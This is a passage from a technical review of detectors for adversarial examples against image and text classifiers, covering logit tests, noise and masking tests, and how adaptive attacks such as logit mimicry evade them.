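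Unlike the two threshold rules, this detector must be trained on adversarial examples. Uelwer and colleagues attacked every training image and trained the detector on equal numbers of original and attacked images. Their baseline was the rule of Kwon and colleagues, with the threshold chosen by an algorithm instead of by hand. They tested both detectors on three networks, with four attacks and with mixtures of two attacks. One of the four was the boundary attack, which uses only the predicted class and moves the altered image gradually towards the original while keeping it misclassified. The table gives the percentage of images that each detector correctly identified as original or adversarial on two of the networks. Half the images were originals, so guessing would score about 50%.

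| Attack | VGG19, gap rule | VGG19, all logits | ResNet18, gap rule | ResNet18, all logits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 71.6 | 82.1 | 70.4 | 72.6 |
| BIM | 85.2 | 98.7 | 85.5 | 89.5 |
| Boundary | 97.5 | 96.3 | 97.2 | 96.3 |
| Carlini-Wagner | 89.9 | 90.1 | 93.5 | 93.6 |
| Carlini-Wagner and BIM | 67.4 | 89.9 | 70.5 | 88.3 |
| Boundary and BIM | 73.5 | 95.9 | 72.7 | 90.1 |

Against the boundary and Carlini-Wagner attacks, which end close to a boundary, the other eight logits add almost nothing. They help when the mixture also includes BIM, and a simple calculation suggests why. Suppose a gap rule sorts 90% of originals and 90% of Carlini-Wagner examples correctly but misses every BIM example. If originals make up half of the test images and each attack a quarter, the rule scores 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.9 = 67.5%, almost exactly the figure for VGG19. A single threshold can't flag both small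 and large gaps, but the gap rule does much better on BIM alone, presumably because it is then fitted to flag large ones.

The results make the learned detector look better than it is, for two reasons. Its accuracy on BIM was highest where the attack changed the images most. It was 98.7% on VGG19, where the average L2 change was 8.99, 89.5% on ResNet18 (0.23) and 83.6% on GoogLeNet (0.05). The detector was also tested on the same attacks it was trained on, none of which took it into account. A separate problem is that about 40% of the images altered by FGSM still received the correct label, so the FGSM accuracy partly measures how well the detector finds changes that did not cause a misclassification.

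Introspection-Net, Aigrain and Detyniecki's detector, is a neural network with three layers of 128 units that uses a classifier's logits to estimate whether the classifier's prediction is correct. It should therefore give low scores to ordinary mistakes and images of unknown kinds as well as to adversarial examples. The training set contained 5,000 ordinary images and 700 from each of eight problem groups: errors, three kinds of adversarial example, two kinds of noise and two unrelated image collections. The test images came from the same groups.

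Aigrain and Detyniecki compared it with the softmax confidence of Hendrycks and Gimpel and with the Trust Score, which checks a prediction against the nearest training examples. The table gives the AUROC for each method.

| Dataset and attack | Softmax confidence | Trust Score | Introspection-Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, BIM | 0.76 | 0.90 | 0.96 |
| MNIST, FGSM | 0.86 | 0.89 | 0.98 |
| MNIST, DeepFool | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
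| CIFAR-10, BIM | 0.14 | 0.56 | 0.98 |
| CIFAR-10, FGSM | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.94 |
| CIFAR-10, DeepFool | 0.95 | 0.91 | 0.89 |

The AUROC of 0.14 is far below the 0.5 of random guessing, which means that BIM examples usually had higher confidence than correctly classified images. Introspection-Net could learn to flag that pattern. On DeepFool examples from CIFAR-10, whose average confidence was only 54%, plain softmax confidence worked better than the trained network. Introspection-Net also had an AUROC of only 0.70 for detecting ordinary mistakes on CIFAR-10. The attacks targeted only the classifier. Aigrain and Detyniecki say that one of the method's main drawbacks is that it needs adversarial training data.

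### Correcting the logits

Li and colleagues tried to recover the right label instead of rejecting the image. Their correction network takes the 1,000 logits of an ImageNet classifier, passes them through a hidden layer of 10,000 units and outputs 1,000 corrected logits. They trained it to predict the true label from a mixture of about 30% clean and 70% adversarial logits. It never sees the image. (It can also serve as a detector, by treating any change of label as an alarm.)

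PGD reduced the accuracy of a ResNet-50 from 76.1% to zero, and correction brought it back to 72.4%. Correction also lowered accuracy on clean images from 76.1% to 73.9%, because the correction network wrongly "corrected" some of them. On 1,000 test images that the ResNet-50 had originally classified correctly, the correction network recovered 75.4% of labels after PGD, but only 41.9% without its hidden layer.

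With another classifier, DenseNet-121, accuracy was 74.5% on clean images but 88.3% on images that had gone through PGD and correction. Many images that were misclassified when clean were therefore classified correctly after attack and correction. The extra information must have come from the attack itself. PGD uses the correct label to compute its loss, and pushing the image away from that label probably leaves a trace that identifies it. Li and colleagues compare this to "label leaking", a known effect in adversarial training. In such cases the correction network is recovering the label the attacker used more than it is undoing the attack's effect on the classifier.

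If so, the network should do worse when the attack leaves a different trace, and Li and colleagues tested this on the ResNet-50. Each row of the table shows a correction network trained on one attack, and each entry gives the percentage of labels it recovered. MIM is a variant of BIM that adds momentum to the steps.

| Trained on | Tested on PGD | Tested on MIM | Tested on DeepFool | Tested on Carlini-Wagner |
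|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 75.4 | 85.7 | 54.5 | 10.3 |
| MIM | 70.3 | 87.8 | 52.7 | 9.1 |
| DeepFool | 0.0 | 0.1 | 76.1 | 19.2 |
| Carlini-Wagner | 4.4 | 5.2 | 73.5 | 66.8 |

PGD and MIM are similar attacks, and a correction network trained on either also works on the other. A network trained on DeepFool examples recovers none of the labels after a PGD attack. A network trained on Carlini-Wagner examples also corrects DeepFool examples, but it reduced accuracy on the clean test images from 100% to 82.8%. All four attacks targeted only the classifier, so the zeros in the table occurred even though no attack was designed to evade the correction network.

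Li and colleagues also found that, for PGD, the logits of a few classes, most prominently "manhole cover", contributed most to the correction for a large share of the images, whatever the images showed. When they lowered the logits of the ten most influential classes by 20, the correction almost always failed, even for images that had nothing to do with those classes.

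## Detectors that alter the input and watch the logits move

Among the five invented images, both threshold rules missed the moderately confident attack, a cat labelled "dog". A natural photograph of a dog could easily have the same three logits, so no detector could separate the two images from these numbers alone. A detector can get more information by altering the image slightly, running the classifier again and measuring how the logits change.

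Researchers have tried altering the input with random noise, blurring, deleted words and masks that cover part of a picture. *The Odds are Odd* (Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann, 2019) makes the fullest use of the logits. Its test adds random noise to the input and checks whether the logits shift from the predicted class towards one particular other class.

### The log-odds noise test

Suppose the classifier predicts class $y$ for an image $x$. For every other class $k$, the test starts from the log-odds of $k$ against $y$:

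$$\ell_{y,k}(x) = z_k(x) - z_y(x)$$

These values are all negative, because $y$ has the largest logit. The one nearest zero is the logit margin with its sign reversed. The test then goes as follows:

1. Add random noise η to the image, run the classifier on the noisy copy and record the shift in each log-odds value, $g_{y,k}(x,\eta) = \ell_{y,k}(x+\eta) - \ell_{y,k}(x)$. A positive shift means that class $k$ has gained on the predicted class.
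2. Repeat this with many samples of noise and average the shifts for each $k$.
3. Standardise each average. Subtract $\mu_{y,k}$, the mean shift for natural images of class $y$, and divide by $\sigma_{y,k}$, the standard deviation of those shifts. Call the result $\bar g_{y,k}(x)$.
4. Compare each standardised shift with a threshold $\tau_{y,k}$ for that pair of classes, and flag the image if any shift reaches its threshold:

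$$\max_{k \neq y}\left(\bar g_{y,k}(x) - \tau_{y,k}\right) \ge 0$$

5. To correct the label as well, choose the class $k$ whose shift exceeds its threshold by the most.

The defender computes $\mu_{y,k}$ and $\sigma_{y,k}$ once, from noisy copies of the training images. Standardising matters because noise affects some pairs of classes much more than others, even on unattacked images.

The attacked cat shows how this works. The table gives its logits without noise and on three noisy copies, with invented numbers.

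| Image | Cat | Dog | Truck | Cat minus dog | Truck minus dog |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without noise | 5.0 | 12.0 | 2.0 | −7.0 | −10.0 |
| Noisy copy 1 | 6.0 | 10.0 | 4.0 | −4.0 | −6.0 |
| Noisy copy 2 | 5.6 | 10.4 | 3.6 | −4.8 | −6.8 |
| Noisy copy 3 | 6.4 | 9.6 | 4.4 | −3.2 | −5.2 |

All three copies still have the label "dog", so a detector that watched only the label would notice nothing. On average, cat has gained 3.0 on dog and truck has gained 4.0. Truck has gained more, but suppose that noise has the same kind of effect on natural photographs of dogs: truck typically gains 2.8, with a standard deviation of 1.5, while cat gains only 0.6, with a standard deviation of 0.8. The standardised shifts are then

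$$\bar g_{\text{dog,cat}} = \frac{3.0 - 0.6}{0.8} = 3.0 \qquad \bar g_{\text{dog,truck}} = \frac{4.0 - 2.8}{1.5} = 0.8$$

If the thresholds are 2.0 for cat and 2.5 for truck, cat exceeds its threshold by 1.0 and truck falls short by 1.7. The test flags the image and corrects the label to "cat". If cat gained 0.8 and truck gained 3.4 on a natural photograph of a dog, the standardised shifts would be 0.25 and 0.4, and the photograph would pass.

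With ten classes there are 90 thresholds, one for each ordered pair, and the test compares each image against nine of them. A single false alarm is enough to reject a natural image. If each comparison had a 1% chance of a false alarm, independently of the others, the test would flag 8.6% of natural images, so each threshold has to be set for a false-alarm rate below the overall target.

The test relies on some knowledge of the attack, although Roth and colleagues describe it as attack-agnostic and no attack appears in its formulas. They chose its thresholds on a held-out mixture of natural and attacked images, maximizing the detection rate while keeping the false positive rate below 1%. They expected better results on L2 attacks if they calibrated the test on L2 examples instead of L∞ ones.

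The main drawback is the amount of computation. The full version draws 256 noisy copies for each of several types and strengths of noise, tests the image against each type, and takes a majority vote. Using only the best type of noise and fewer copies made the test about ten times faster with no large loss in performance.

### Why noise moves the scores back

Training normally makes a classifier stable under small amounts of noise, so on natural images the log-odds should hardly move, apart from a slight loss of certainty. An attack, by contrast, searches for a change that works on one exact set of pixels. Roth and colleagues conjecture that such changes overfit to those pixels. Write $x^*$ for the natural image and Δ for the attacker's change. Since the order of addition makes no difference,

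$$(x^* + \Delta) + \eta = (x^* + \eta) + \Delta$$

Adding noise to an adversarial example gives the same image as adding that noise to the original and then applying the attacker's change. The attacker designed the change for the clean original, so if it works less well on the noisy one, the true class's logit rises relative to the logit of the wrong class.

The true class should gain more from added noise than other classes because the adversarial example is very close to its original. For PGD at 8/255 on CIFAR-10, the distance between them averaged 7.5% of the distance to the nearest other image in the dataset. As Roth and colleagues increased the noise, the true class's probability at first rose faster than any other class's, but it never became the largest. Adding noise and reading off the new label is therefore not enough in general, so the test uses the direction in which the logits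 shift.

Roth and colleagues also mapped the probability of the true class around adversarial examples. One axis runs from the natural image through the adversarial example and beyond, and the other runs in a random direction at right angles to it. They averaged the probability at each point over many such random directions. It is low in a narrow, cone-shaped region around the adversarial example, which they call an adversarial cone, and higher on both sides. The cone can extend far in the direction of the attack. In another plot, for an untargeted attack, the true class still had a low probability at ten times the original perturbation. Random noise moves the image almost entirely sideways, towards the region where the true class has a higher probability.

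The map is an average, so it doesn't show that every adversarial example lies in such a cone. The paper also doesn't establish which kinds of network have these cones or why.

A short calculation shows that the noise test measures something different from the logit margin. If the log-odds were a linear function of the pixels, symmetric noise would raise them as often as it lowered them, and the average shift would be zero whatever the margin. The average can differ from zero only if the log-odds curve. For a smooth network and weak, independent noise with variance $s^2$ in each colour value,

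$$\mathbb{E}_\eta\left[g_{y,k}(x,\eta)\right] \approx \frac{s^2}{2}\sum_i \frac{\partial^2 \ell_{y,k}}{\partial x_i^2}$$

The sum includes the curvature for every colour value. Inside a narrow cone, steps in most sideways directions move the logits toward the true class, so many small curvatures add up to a noticeable shift. Many image classifiers are piecewise linear instead of smooth, and in those the shift comes from noise that moves the image from one linear piece to another. Two images can therefore have identical logits and still respond differently to noise.

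### Results against standard attacks

Roth and colleagues tested the detector mainly on 20-step L∞ PGD. They used a budget of 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and 2/255 on ImageNet, the smallest budget for each dataset at which nearly all attacks succeeded.

| Dataset | Network | Natural images flagged | PGD examples flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Wide ResNet | 0.2% | 99.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | 7-layer network | 0.8% | 95.0% |
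| CIFAR-10 | 4-layer network | 1.4% | 93.8% |
| ImageNet | Inception V3 | 1.9% | 99.6% |
| ImageNet | ResNet-101 | 0.8% | 99.8% |
| ImageNet | ResNet-18 | 0.6% | 99.8% |
| ImageNet | VGG11 | 0.5% | 99.9% |
| ImageNet | VGG16 | 0.3% | 99.9% |

The detection rate stayed nearly constant between 10 and 1,000 PGD steps. Weaker attacks were harder to detect, but they also fooled the classifier less often.

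The test did somewhat worse against two L2 attacks on the 7-layer network. It flagged 96.1% of L2 PGD examples and 1.0% of natural images. For the Carlini-Wagner attack, it flagged 91.6% of the examples and 4.8% of natural images. It missed a larger share of Carlini-Wagner examples than of L∞ PGD examples on the same network, even though its false-alarm rate was six times as high.

A separate logistic regression for each predicted class corrects the labels, after training on the standardised shifts of PGD examples. This correction raised the wide ResNet's accuracy under PGD from 2.6% to 92.7%, while its clean accuracy fell from 96.2% to 96.0%. Under the Carlini-Wagner attack, the 7-layer network reached 77.9% accuracy with correction.

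The paper compares the 92.7% with 55.2% for an adversarially trained wide ResNet. That comparison is unfair to adversarial training, because PGD attacked the adversarially trained network directly but ignored the noise test. When the same researchers accounted for the noise in their attack, the detection rate on the wide ResNet fell to 71.4%.

A simpler noise test measures how much the softmax probabilities change, without asking which class gains. Yu, Hu and colleagues (2019), in *A New Defense Against Adversarial Images*, add up the absolute changes in all the probabilities:

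$$\Delta_{\text{noise}} = \sum_k \left|p_k(x) - p_k(x+\eta)\right|$$

On ImageNet with a ResNet-101, this number alone separated natural images from standard attacks. Yu and colleagues point out that part of the separation comes from how standard attacks work. If an attack drives the wrong class's probability close to 1, that probability can fall further when noise is added, so the change looks larger.

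*Robust Detection of Directional Adversarial Attacks in Deep Neural Networks* (Malatyński and Jaworek-Korjakowska, 2026) applies a noise test to classifiers that sort chest X-rays, brain scans and retinal photographs into healthy and diseased. The test adds Gaussian noise to an image eight times, takes the median change in the output and flags the image if that median exceeds twice the standard deviation of the changes seen on clean images. Averaged over three networks, three datasets and four attacks (FGSM, BIM, PGD and DeepFool), it flagged 94.8% of attacked images and 3.0% of clean ones.

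Several choices made this test easier. The iterative attacks stopped as soon as the label changed, which tends to leave the image near the boundary, where a little noise can restore the original label. The evaluation also left out failed attacks and images that the classifier had misclassified when clean. Malatyński and Jaworek-Korjakowska argue that it is hard to design an attack that withstands noise, but they did not try one.

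### Distance from the boundary

On CIFAR-10, Roth and colleagues found that adversarial examples were slightly farther from a decision boundary than natural images, with an average L2 distance of 0.37 compared with 0.27. They measured the distance with DeepFool, adding a binary search to locate the crossing precisely. These distances count against one simple explanation for the results above, that disturbances affect adversarial examples more because those examples lie unusually close to a boundary.

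PGD moves the image well past the point where the wrong class overtakes the true one, which explains much of this. On a straight line from the natural image to the adversarial example, the two classes had equal logits 43% of the way along on average, so more than half of the change lay beyond that point.

This is bad news for a plain low-margin test, which relies on two assumptions: that a small logit margin indicates a nearby boundary, and that attacked images are nearer the boundary than natural ones. Here the second assumption was false on average. Even a detector that knew every input margin exactly would tend to reject natural images before these adversarial examples. (DeepFool gives only an upper bound on each distance, but the same procedure produced both averages.)

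Natural images are very close to a boundary yet stable under noise because few directions lead to the boundary within a short distance. In 3,072 dimensions, a random step of length 1.74, the L2 size of a full 8/255 change, typically moves the image only about 0.03 in any given direction. An attacker can find a direction that reaches the boundary after 0.27, but random noise will almost never move the image that far in that direction.

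The Carlini-Wagner attack minimises the change to an image, so the altered image should end just past the decision boundary. In *Detection of Iterative Adversarial Attacks via Counter Attack*, Rottmann, Maag and colleagues (2020) use this to detect such images by attacking each incoming image again and measuring how much the second attack changes it. An image that has already undergone the Carlini-Wagner attack usually needs a much smaller change than a natural one. The best AUROC in their tests on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet was 0.9973. They also prove, under stated assumptions, that a successful attack of this kind converges to a point on the boundary, which explains why the detector works so well against it. They note that the argument does not necessarily extend to attacks that do not minimise the change.

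Yu and colleagues counted the gradient steps needed to change the predicted label of an ImageNet image. The count could not be used to distinguish standard adversarial images from natural ones, because both needed only a few steps.

An adversarial image's closeness to the decision boundary can also help recover the right label. In *Rectifying Adversarial Examples Using Their Vulnerabilities*, Morimoto, Morita and Ono (2026) assume a detector has already flagged the image. They attack the image again until its label changes, then adopt the new label. This is easiest when the original attack made a minimal change. They consider it harder after black-box attacks, which have no access to the network's gradients and can leave the image farther from the boundary, and after targeted attacks towards a class the network originally considered unlikely.

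### Simplifying the image

Instead of adding noise, a detector can remove detail from the image. *Feature Squeezing* (Xu, Evans and Qi, 2017) reduces the number of colours or smooths the image, then compares the softmax probabilities before and after. These simplifications are meant to remove much of the attacker's change but little of what the classifier needs.

Reducing a colour value between 0 and 1 to $b$ bits means multiplying it by $2^b - 1$, rounding to a whole number and dividing by $2^b - 1$. With one bit, every value becomes 0 or 1. If an attacker raises a pixel of a handwritten digit from 0.15 to 0.40, both values round to 0 and the change disappears. Smoothing replaces each pixel with the median of a small window around it, or with an average of similar patches elsewhere in the image.

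The score is the total absolute change in the probabilities, so it runs from 0 to 2. If the original image has probabilities of 0.9, 0.1 and 0 and the simplified one has 0.2, 0.8 and 0, the score is 0.7 + 0.7 = 1.4. The detector simplifies the image in two or three ways and keeps the highest score. Its threshold is chosen using only natural images, with a target false positive rate below 5%.

Xu and colleagues tested eleven attack configurations: FGSM, BIM, DeepFool, two targeted versions of JSMA (which changes only a few pixels, but by large amounts), and two targeted versions of the Carlini-Wagner attack in each of three norms. They omitted DeepFool on MNIST and JSMA on ImageNet.

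| Dataset | Successful attacks flagged | Natural images flagged |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 98.2% | 4.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 84.5% | 4.9% |
| ImageNet | 85.9% | 8.3% |

The detection rates behind these averages vary widely by attack. On CIFAR-10, the detector caught every L2 Carlini-Wagner example but only 55% of BIM examples and 21% of FGSM examples. The log-odds test, by contrast, caught a higher share of PGD examples than of Carlini-Wagner examples.

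Xu and colleagues suspect that FGSM and BIM escape detection because they change the image more, but their measurements do not support this for BIM. On CIFAR-10, BIM changed images by an average of 0.008 in L∞ and 0.37 in L2. The L∞ version of the Carlini-Wagner attack made larger changes in both norms, at least 0.012 and 0.45, and the detector caught 98% to 100% of its examples. BIM also keeps altering the image after the label has changed, which may matter more than the size of the change, though Xu and colleagues did not test this.

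### Removing part of the input

Adding Gaussian noise to a sentence makes no sense, but a detector can delete a word. Many attacks on text classifiers replace a few words with near-synonyms until the prediction changes. Mosca, Rando-Ramirez and colleagues (2022), in *That Is a Suspicious Reaction!*, reasoned that the prediction should depend heavily on those replacements. They remove each word in turn, putting a marker for an unknown word in its place, and compute

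$$\mathrm{WDR}(x_i) = z_{y}(x \setminus x_i) - \max_{k \neq y} z_k(x \setminus x_i)$$

Here $y$ is the class predicted for the whole text and $x \setminus x_i$ is the text without word $i$. The word-level differential reaction (WDR) is the logit margin of the original prediction after the deletion. It is negative if the deletion changes the predicted class.

Their example is a scathing film review. An attack made the classifier label it positive by replacing "worst" with "tough" and "sick" with "silly".

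| Removed from the original | WDR | Removed from the attacked version | WDR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 6.89 | Nothing | 4.02 |
| worst | 3.43 | tough | −3.64 |
| sick | 6.76 | silly | −2.75 |
| absolutely | 6.86 | absolutely | 0.79 |
| realized | 6.89 | realized | 2.43 |

Deleting any one word from the original review leaves its label unchanged, but deleting either of the replacement words from the attacked version changes the label. Words the attacker left unchanged also matter more in the attacked version, where deleting "absolutely" lowers the margin from 4.02 to 0.79.

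The detector sorts the scores of all the words and passes them to XGBoost, a classifier built from many small decision trees. Mosca and colleagues trained it on 1,500 natural film reviews and 1,500 attacked ones, all made with one attack, PWWS. On new reviews, it caught 94.2% of PWWS examples. Without retraining, it also caught 97.3% of examples from TextFooler, 95.5% from the improved genetic algorithm and 96.3% from BAE. These results are better evidence that the detector generalizes than a test on PWWS alone would be, though all four attacks work by replacing words.

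False alarms were much more common than in the log-odds test. In one PWWS experiment, the detector caught 95.2% of attacked reviews but flagged 10.5% of natural ones. Lowering the threshold to catch 98.4% raised the false positive rate to 17.7%.

Short texts were harder still, and the detector's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, fell from 92.1 to 74.1 when Mosca and colleagues moved it from long reviews to short ones. In a short, unaltered review, one or two words may decide the prediction, just as an attacker's replacements do in an altered one. The method also runs the classifier once for every word, which takes a lot of computation for long texts. Mosca and colleagues left adaptive attacks to future work.

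The equivalent for images is to cover one small area at a time. Li, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Learning Models Are Vulnerable, but Adversarial Examples Are Even More Vulnerable*, slide a dark square across the image and run the classifier at each position. Their score, sliding mask confidence entropy, is the average uncertainty of the softmax output:

$$H = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{s=1}^{M}\sum_{k} p_k^{(s)}\log_2\frac{1}{p_k^{(s)}}$$

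where $M$ is the number of mask positions and $p_k^{(s)}$ is the probability of class $k$ with the mask at position $s$. The default rule flags an image if $H$ is above 0.1. That is a strict limit. If all the probability is split between two classes, an entropy of 0.1 corresponds to a confidence of about 98.7%.

The formula computes the entropy separately at each mask position and never compares positions with one another or with the uncovered image. It therefore does not measure how much the prediction fluctuates when the mask moves, although Li and colleagues present the score that way. If the classifier were certain of "cat" at half the positions and certain of "dog" at the other half, $H$ would be zero. An image whose prediction stayed the same everywhere at 90% confidence would have an entropy of about 0.47 or more, and the detector would flag it. The score is closer to the softmax confidence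 of Hendrycks and Gimpel, averaged over partly covered copies of the image, than to the word-removal score.

The results fit this reading. Li and colleagues tested ten attacks on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18, using about 200 images per attack, half of them clean. The table shows results for five of these attacks with a 7-by-7-pixel mask. The last column is calculated from the paper's reported precision and recall.

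| Attack | Correctly sorted | Attacked images flagged | Clean images flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| JSMA | 96.0% | 97% | 5% |
| DeepFool | 90.0% | 95% | 15% |
| FGSM | 85.5% | 93% | 22% |
| PGD | 76.0% | 75% | 23% |
| BIM | 62.5% | 81% | 56% |

The detector does well on DeepFool, which stops near the decision boundary, and poorly on PGD and BIM, which often cause confident mistakes. The number of clean images flagged varies from row to row because Li and colleagues tried several thresholds for each attack and reported the best result. A defender who does not know which attack to expect cannot choose the threshold that way.

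## Why logit tests fail against an attacker who knows them

Most of the detection rates so far come from fixed attacks, which ignore the detector. Among detectors that use logits, researchers have studied the log-odds noise test most closely under adaptive attacks. It flags an image if random noise shifts the logits too far from the predicted class towards another class. Its inventors and two other groups attacked it with full knowledge of how it works, and a fourth group tested it against attackers with less access.

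### The two terms in the log-odds shift

Tramèr and colleagues explain the failure by splitting the average shift into two terms. For the predicted class $y$ and another class $k$,

$$\mathbb{E}_\eta\left[g_{y,k}(x,\eta)\right] = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_\eta\left[z_k(x+\eta) - z_y(x+\eta)\right]}_{s_1} + \underbrace{z_y(x) - z_k(x)}_{s_2}$$

$s_1$ measures sensitivity to noise and is high when noise often lets class $k$ overtake the predicted class. $s_2$ is the predicted class's lead over $k$ without noise. When $k$ is the runner-up, $s_2$ equals the logit margin, and an unusually large value means the classifier is more confident than usual. The shift is therefore the lead without noise minus the average lead with noise.

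The classifier labelled the attacked cat image in the previous section "dog". The "dog" logit exceeded the "cat" logit by 7.0 without noise and by 4.0 on average with noise, so $s_2 = 7.0$, $s_1 = -4.0$ and the shift is 3.0. With the mean, standard deviation and threshold from that example, the test flags an image labelled "dog" if noise raises the "cat" logit by an average of 2.2 or more relative to the "dog" logit. The table applies this limit to four more invented images, all labelled "dog".

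| Image | $s_1$ | $s_2$ | Shift | Flagged? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural photograph of a dog | −6.2 | 7.0 | 0.8 | No |
| Cat altered by PGD | −14.0 | 25.0 | 11.0 | Yes |
| Cat altered by Carlini-Wagner | 3.0 | 0.2 | 3.2 | Yes |
| Cat altered to have ordinary logits | −6.2 | 7.0 | 0.8 | No |

PGD examples stand out on $s_2$ because of their large leads, and Carlini-Wagner examples stand out on $s_1$ because they lie very close to the boundary. In both cases, the test detects a pattern that the particular attack tends to produce.

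The attacker can avoid both habits because $s_1$ and $s_2$ only compare the predicted class with the others and don't use the correct label. A wrong prediction can therefore have the same $s_1$ and $s_2$ as a right one, as in the last row of the table. According to Tramèr and colleagues, an attack evades the test if it finds a misclassified image that resists noise at least as well as an average natural image and is classified with no more confidence.

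### The inventors' own adaptive test

Roth and colleagues tested an attacker who knew about the noise. They ran PGD on a loss averaged over 100 noisy copies of the image, with noise from the same source as the detector's, so that the image would still get the wrong label after the detector added noise. They also tried attacking the statistical test directly but found that averaging over noise worked better. The table compares the results on CIFAR-10 with those for ordinary PGD.

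| Network | Ordinary PGD: natural images flagged | Ordinary PGD: attacks flagged | Noise-averaged PGD: natural images flagged | Noise-averaged PGD: attacks flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wide ResNet | 0.2% | 99.1% | 4.5% | 71.4% |
| 7-layer network | 0.8% | 95.0% | 2.8% | 75.5% |
| 4-layer network | 1.4% | 93.8% | 4.1% | 81.3% |

The detection rates fell even though the false positive rates rose. With label correction, all three networks still classified about 56% of the attacked images correctly. Roth and colleagues concluded that an attacker who knew about the defence could not evade it.

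The two terms explain why this attack was weaker than it looked. Averaging over noise lowers $s_1$, but the attack still rewards a large lead without noise, so $s_2$ stays abnormally high. Suppose the wrong class leads by 40 without noise and by 30 with it. The noise doesn't change the label, but the lead shifts by 10 and the test flags the image. To evade the test, the attacker has to bring the two leads close together, which the noise-averaged loss doesn't do.

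### Attacks that aim for ordinary logits

Tramèr and colleagues repeated the evaluation on CIFAR-10 with the code that the test's inventors released, a wide ResNet and the same L∞ budget of 8/255. They searched for altered images whose logits resembled those of a natural image from another class, rather than making the wrong class as strong as possible. This controls $s_2$ but does not account for the noise. The attack fooled the classifier every time, and with one source of noise the test caught only 17% of the examples.

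With ten sources of noise, the test caught 10% of the adversarial examples. Tramèr and colleagues attribute the lower detection rate to the thresholds, which have to change to keep the false positive rate the same when the detector makes more comparisons. The extra noise also meant that the defence needed a lot of computation, since it had to run the classifier on thousands of noisy copies of each image.

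The next version of the attack also had to make the logits look ordinary under noise, which gave it control of both terms. It still fooled the classifier every time, and detection fell to 0%, even though the test continued to flag some natural images.

The 17% is informative because that attack was not designed to withstand noise. If adversarial changes overfit to exact pixels, as Roth and colleagues conjectured, most of these evidently did not overfit enough for the test to detect them. Tramèr and colleagues point out that in logistic regression, a simple linear classifier, confidence and resistance to noise are directly related because both depend on the distance to the decision boundary. If this relationship holds even loosely in deep networks, an image with ordinary logits will often have ordinary resistance to noise.

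Hosseini, Kannan and Poovendran (2019), in *Are Odds Really Odd?*, independently developed a very similar attack. They used a ResNet-56 with 92.7% accuracy on CIFAR-10, the same budget, and 1,000 test images. Their attack, logit mimicry, tries to match the average logits of natural images in the target class, both with and without noise. For comparison, they also ran an attack that pushes the wrong class's logit towards a lead of 50, and a version of it that averages over noise, as Roth and colleagues had done.

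They also built a stronger detector, a small neural network that takes as input an image's ten logits and the ten average logits of its noisy copies. It can learn which patterns in those twenty numbers suggest an attack. The table gives the share of attacked images that each detector caught at a false positive rate of 5%. The noise level is the standard deviation of the noise, for colour values that run from −1 to 1.

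| Detector | Noise level | Large-lead attack | Noise-averaged attack | Logit mimicry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log-odds test | 0.01 | 55.4% | 51.8% | 0.9% |
| Log-odds test | 0.1 | 99.9% | 48.8% | 2.2% |
| Log-odds test | 1 | 98.4% | 69.2% | 0.0% |
| Log-odds test | 10 | 98.6% | 88.2% | 0.0% |
| Learned detector | 0.01 | 99.4% | 99.6% | 0.0% |
| Learned detector | 0.1 | 100% | 93.5% | 1.6% |
| Learned detector | 1 | 99.7% | 81.6% | 0.2% |
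| Learned detector | 10 | 99.0% | 92.0% | 0.1% |

Every figure in the last column is below 5%, so a detector that rejected 5% of all images at random would have caught more of the mimicry examples. The noise-averaged attack could also weaken the log-odds test far more than the inventors' results suggested. At a noise level of 0.1 and a stricter false positive rate of 1%, it reduced the test's detection rate from 96.6% to 3.6%.

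The rows for a noise level of 10 support the two-term explanation. Noise that strong pushes about 92% of the colour values to one end of their range, so the noisy copies keep almost nothing of the original image. Their average logits must therefore be nearly the same for every image, so only $s_2$ can separate attacked images from natural ones. The log-odds test still caught 98.6% of the large-lead examples, so it must have detected their excess confidence.

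Hosseini and colleagues also mapped the probability of the true class around their examples. The large-lead examples sat in the "adversarial cones" that Roth and colleagues had described, where the true class is more probable on either side of the example. The mimicry examples did not sit in such cones, and they were nearly as stable under noise as natural images. Adversarial examples can therefore exist without the cones, which result from how certain attacks search.

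### Retraining the detector

A defender could train the detector on the new attack. Hosseini and colleagues did this with mimicry examples, and the retrained detector caught 62.7% of them at a 5% false positive rate. The attack aims for a class average, whereas natural images vary around it, so the detector may have caught the mimicry examples because they looked too typical.

They then updated the attack to account for the retrained detector, and detection fell to 1.7%. Finally, they alternated between attacking and retraining for 25 rounds. In each round they generated 1,000 new examples that evaded the current detector, then trained the detector on those examples and 1,000 natural images.

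| Detector | Logit mimicry caught | Attack adapted to this detector caught |
|---|---|---|
| Trained once on mimicry examples | 62.7% | 1.7% |
| Trained for 25 rounds | 83.1% | 2.9% |

Retraining made the detector much better at catching the earlier attack but hardly helped against an attacker who could respond to the final version. The 83.1% figure alone is therefore misleading about how much the defence improved.

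### Ten earlier detectors

These results had a precedent in 2017, when Carlini and Wagner tested ten detectors from seven papers on MNIST and CIFAR-10. They considered an attacker who did not know about the detector, one who knew everything about it, and one who knew the method but not the trained detector. Six of the ten were significantly less effective than believed even against the attacker who did not know about them, and none withstood the attacker who knew everything.

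Several of these detectors relied on real differences that adversarial examples don't need to have. One, from Hendrycks and Gimpel, used principal component analysis, which writes an image as a weighted sum of patterns, ordered by how much their weights vary across the dataset. Adversarial digits had larger weights on the last patterns. Carlini and Wagner traced this to the border pixels, which are nearly always exactly zero in MNIST but slightly above zero after a typical attack. An attacker can avoid this difference by leaving the border unchanged, and it was absent on CIFAR-10.

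Another detector compared an image's features in the last hidden layer with those of training images from the predicted class, on the theory that adversarial features would be unusual. On CIFAR-10, the adversarial version scored as more typical than the original 80% of the time.

The detector most similar to the log-odds test used dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network. It ran each image through many random versions of the network and flagged the image if the predictions varied too much. The detector still caught 60% of the examples from Carlini and Wagner's first adaptive attack. They found that their objective was badly scaled for gradient descent, replaced it, and then evaded the detector 98% of the time. Roth and colleagues later contrasted their 71.4% detection rate with dropout's 2%, but the 2% came from a second attack designed to fix the weaknesses of the first,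 and the log-odds test had not yet faced an equally careful attack.

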